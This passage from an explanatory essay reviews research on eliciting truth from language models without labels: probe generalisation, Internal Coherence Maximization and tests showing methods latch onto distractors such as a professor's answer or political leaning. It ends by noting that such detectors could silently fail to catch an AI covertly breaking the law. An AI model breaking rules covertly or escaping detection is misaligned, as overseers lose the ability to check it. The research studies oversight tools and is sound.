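Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. An AUROC below 0.5 means the probe tended to rank false negations above true ones. A probe that detected whether "Paris" and "France" belong together would do this, because it would give a high score to "Paris is not in France". Since simple probes succeeded on the strongest model, Bao and colleagues attribute the failures to the weaker models rather than to the probing methods. The same weakness may also be part of why negation consistency hurt VINC-S. If some layers have no shared direction for a statement and its negation, the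 negation-consistency term rewards something else in those layers. EleutherAI did not test that explanation.

On Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or", though on three topics they did notably better with "and". They also worked on exam questions, trivia questions and questions about a supplied passage. When three of the five worked examples in an exam prompt were wrong, the probes did about as well as when all five were right. Bao and colleagues also used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers. The probe accepted about four-fifths of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with about 55% of all the answers.

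This is good evidence that a direction can keep working across many changes in the form of a statement, at least in the more capable models. It makes noise reduction more plausible, because a probe for truth could pass the extra checks without losing accuracy. But the training statements were about matters on which informed people agree, and a careful reader of a passage would accept the same answers as the probe. Bao and colleagues say that their probes likely capture an overlap between widely accepted human beliefs and objective truth. The study didn't test whether the more capable models also represent other people's beliefs more consistently. If they do, truth and human belief become harder to tell apart by consistency as models improve.

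### Internal Coherence Maximization

The most successful method of this kind uses a richer form of coherence. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduces Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels instead of a direction in the activations. Wen and colleagues accept the objection that many prominent features are logically consistent. Their answer is to add mutual predictability, meaning that a model that sees all the labels except one should be able to predict the missing label. The score for a labelled dataset D is

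U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labelled examples) − (the number of contradictions).

Here xᵢ is an example, yᵢ is its label ("True" or "False"), and α sets the weight of mutual predictability. The rules for contradictions are simple. For instance, two different answers to the same maths problem can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B can't be better than A.

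There are far too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give a few examples, typically eight, random labels, and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick an example and have the model label it, with the other labelled examples in its prompt.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, compare the consistent pairs of labels and choose the pair with the highest score.
4. Keep the change if it raises U. If it lowers U by an amount d, keep it with probability e^(−d/T).

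T starts at 10 and gradually falls. The search accepts a change that lowers the score by 1 about 90% of the time when T is 10, but only 37% of the time when T is 1. Accepting such changes early on helps the search escape a poor set of labels. Even when all the initial labels were wrong, accuracy on TruthfulQA fell only moderately.

Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models on the labels ICM produced and compared them with models trained on existing labels. The existing labels were the benchmarks' reference labels for TruthfulQA and the maths problems of GSM8K, and individual crowd workers' judgments for Alpaca, where the task is to choose the more helpful and harmless of two responses.

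| Dataset | CCS | ICM | Existing labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% |
| Alpaca | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% |

The consistency rules seem mainly to have made the search more reliable. Without them, the best results were often just as good, but results varied more because the search was more likely to give every example the same label, as it almost always did on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success. They also found that ICM's labels worked better as training examples than correct labels with the same number of random errors added. They suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task better. If so, the errors in those labels would be systematic, as would the errors in a prediction of somebody's beliefs.

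None of the three datasets can show whether ICM found the truth or a prediction of human belief. A prediction of a well-informed person's verdicts would also match the answer keys of TruthfulQA and GSM8K. The problem is clearest with Alpaca, where the correct answer on each test item is the majority vote of four people, so a perfect prediction of what most people would say would score 100%. ICM's lead over the crowd workers' labels may mean only that it predicts the majority better than one worker does.

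Mutual predictability can distinguish truth from belief, but it can favor either one. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of the onlooker's eight verdicts about the vault, given the other seven, but only 0.85 to each of the eight true answers, given the others. The log probabilities sum to 8 × log 0.9 ≈ −0.84 for the onlooker's verdicts and 8 × log 0.85 ≈ −1.30 for the true answers. Neither set contains a contradiction, so ICM scores the onlooker's verdicts higher. A human point of view may well be easier to continue for a model that has learned to predict human writers.

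One further experiment does bear on the difference between truth and predicted human belief. Wen and colleagues gave a model pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. Five human annotators were right 60% of the time on a test sample, while ICM reached about 80%, nearly the same as training on the correct labels. If ICM had predicted those annotators' answers, it should have scored about 60%, so it must have found something else.

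That is evidence against one version of the human simulator. But the annotators were not much better than chance, so they had no confident shared mistake that ICM could have found instead of the truth. The task is closer to asking about the live wire in the vault, where the onlooker has no opinion, than to asking about the diamond. ICM might also have found the judgments of someone who knows how men's and women's blogs tend to differ.

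*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* also uses ICM to train reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. In the paper's original version, a reward model for Claude 3.5 Haiku was 75.0% accurate, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels. A later version reports an experiment with Claude 4 Sonnet instead. The assistant trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average, scoring higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and code. These results show that the method is useful in practice, but they come from comparisons with judgments of quality rather than from questions that people get wrong.

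ICM also failed at a task that Wen and colleagues designed to be impossible. They secretly decided to prefer any poem that mentioned the sun, then asked a model which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance, because it can only find a concept that is already prominent in how the model approaches the task.

### When truth is not the most prominent concept

Canavan and colleagues tested what happens when some other concept is more salient than truth. Instead of ICM, they used bootstrapped few-shot prompting, a related method that takes much less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. In each round, the model labels examples using a prompt that contains its own labels from the previous round. They also tested CCS, PCA, combinations of many probes, and probes trained on an easier task, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B.

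In one test, the model had to choose the better of two solutions to a GSM8K problem, one correct and one incorrect. The prompt also included a professor's answer, which matched one of the two solutions at random. This reduced the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Less prominent distractions, such as changing the punctuation or tense of one solution, usually shifted accuracy by no more than 5 points for punctuation and 2 for tense. The normalisation method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* did not appreciably reduce the effect of the professor's answer.

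The professor's answer is a good stand-in for an opinion that competes with the truth. Neither the negation requirement in CCS nor the repeated prompting reliably excluded it. Labels that follow the professor's answers are consistent, and a model that has learned the pattern can easily predict each label from the others.

Another test used LIAR, a collection of political statements labelled for both accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was factually correct, every method except combinations of PCA probes produced labels that matched political leaning more closely than accuracy. An 8-billion-parameter model may not know whether many of these statements are accurate, which may partly explain the result. The professor's effect is harder to explain this way, because the same methods did better on the same maths problems without him.

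When the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting tracked toxicity about as closely as sexual explicitness, or more closely. Combining many probes or adding labelled easy examples helped only in some cases.

They also mixed maths problems with political value judgments, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would be confident about the maths and give the value judgments intermediate scores, but the methods were about as confident in the value judgments as in the maths. This is a problem for Burns's confidence test, because a confident score may not reflect any knowledge.

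Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these could go unnoticed in practice. If developers used such a method to catch an AI breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice, they would have no correct labels to check the method's verdicts against. The researchers could see that the methods had found political leaning in LIAR only because they had existing fact-checks to compare with.
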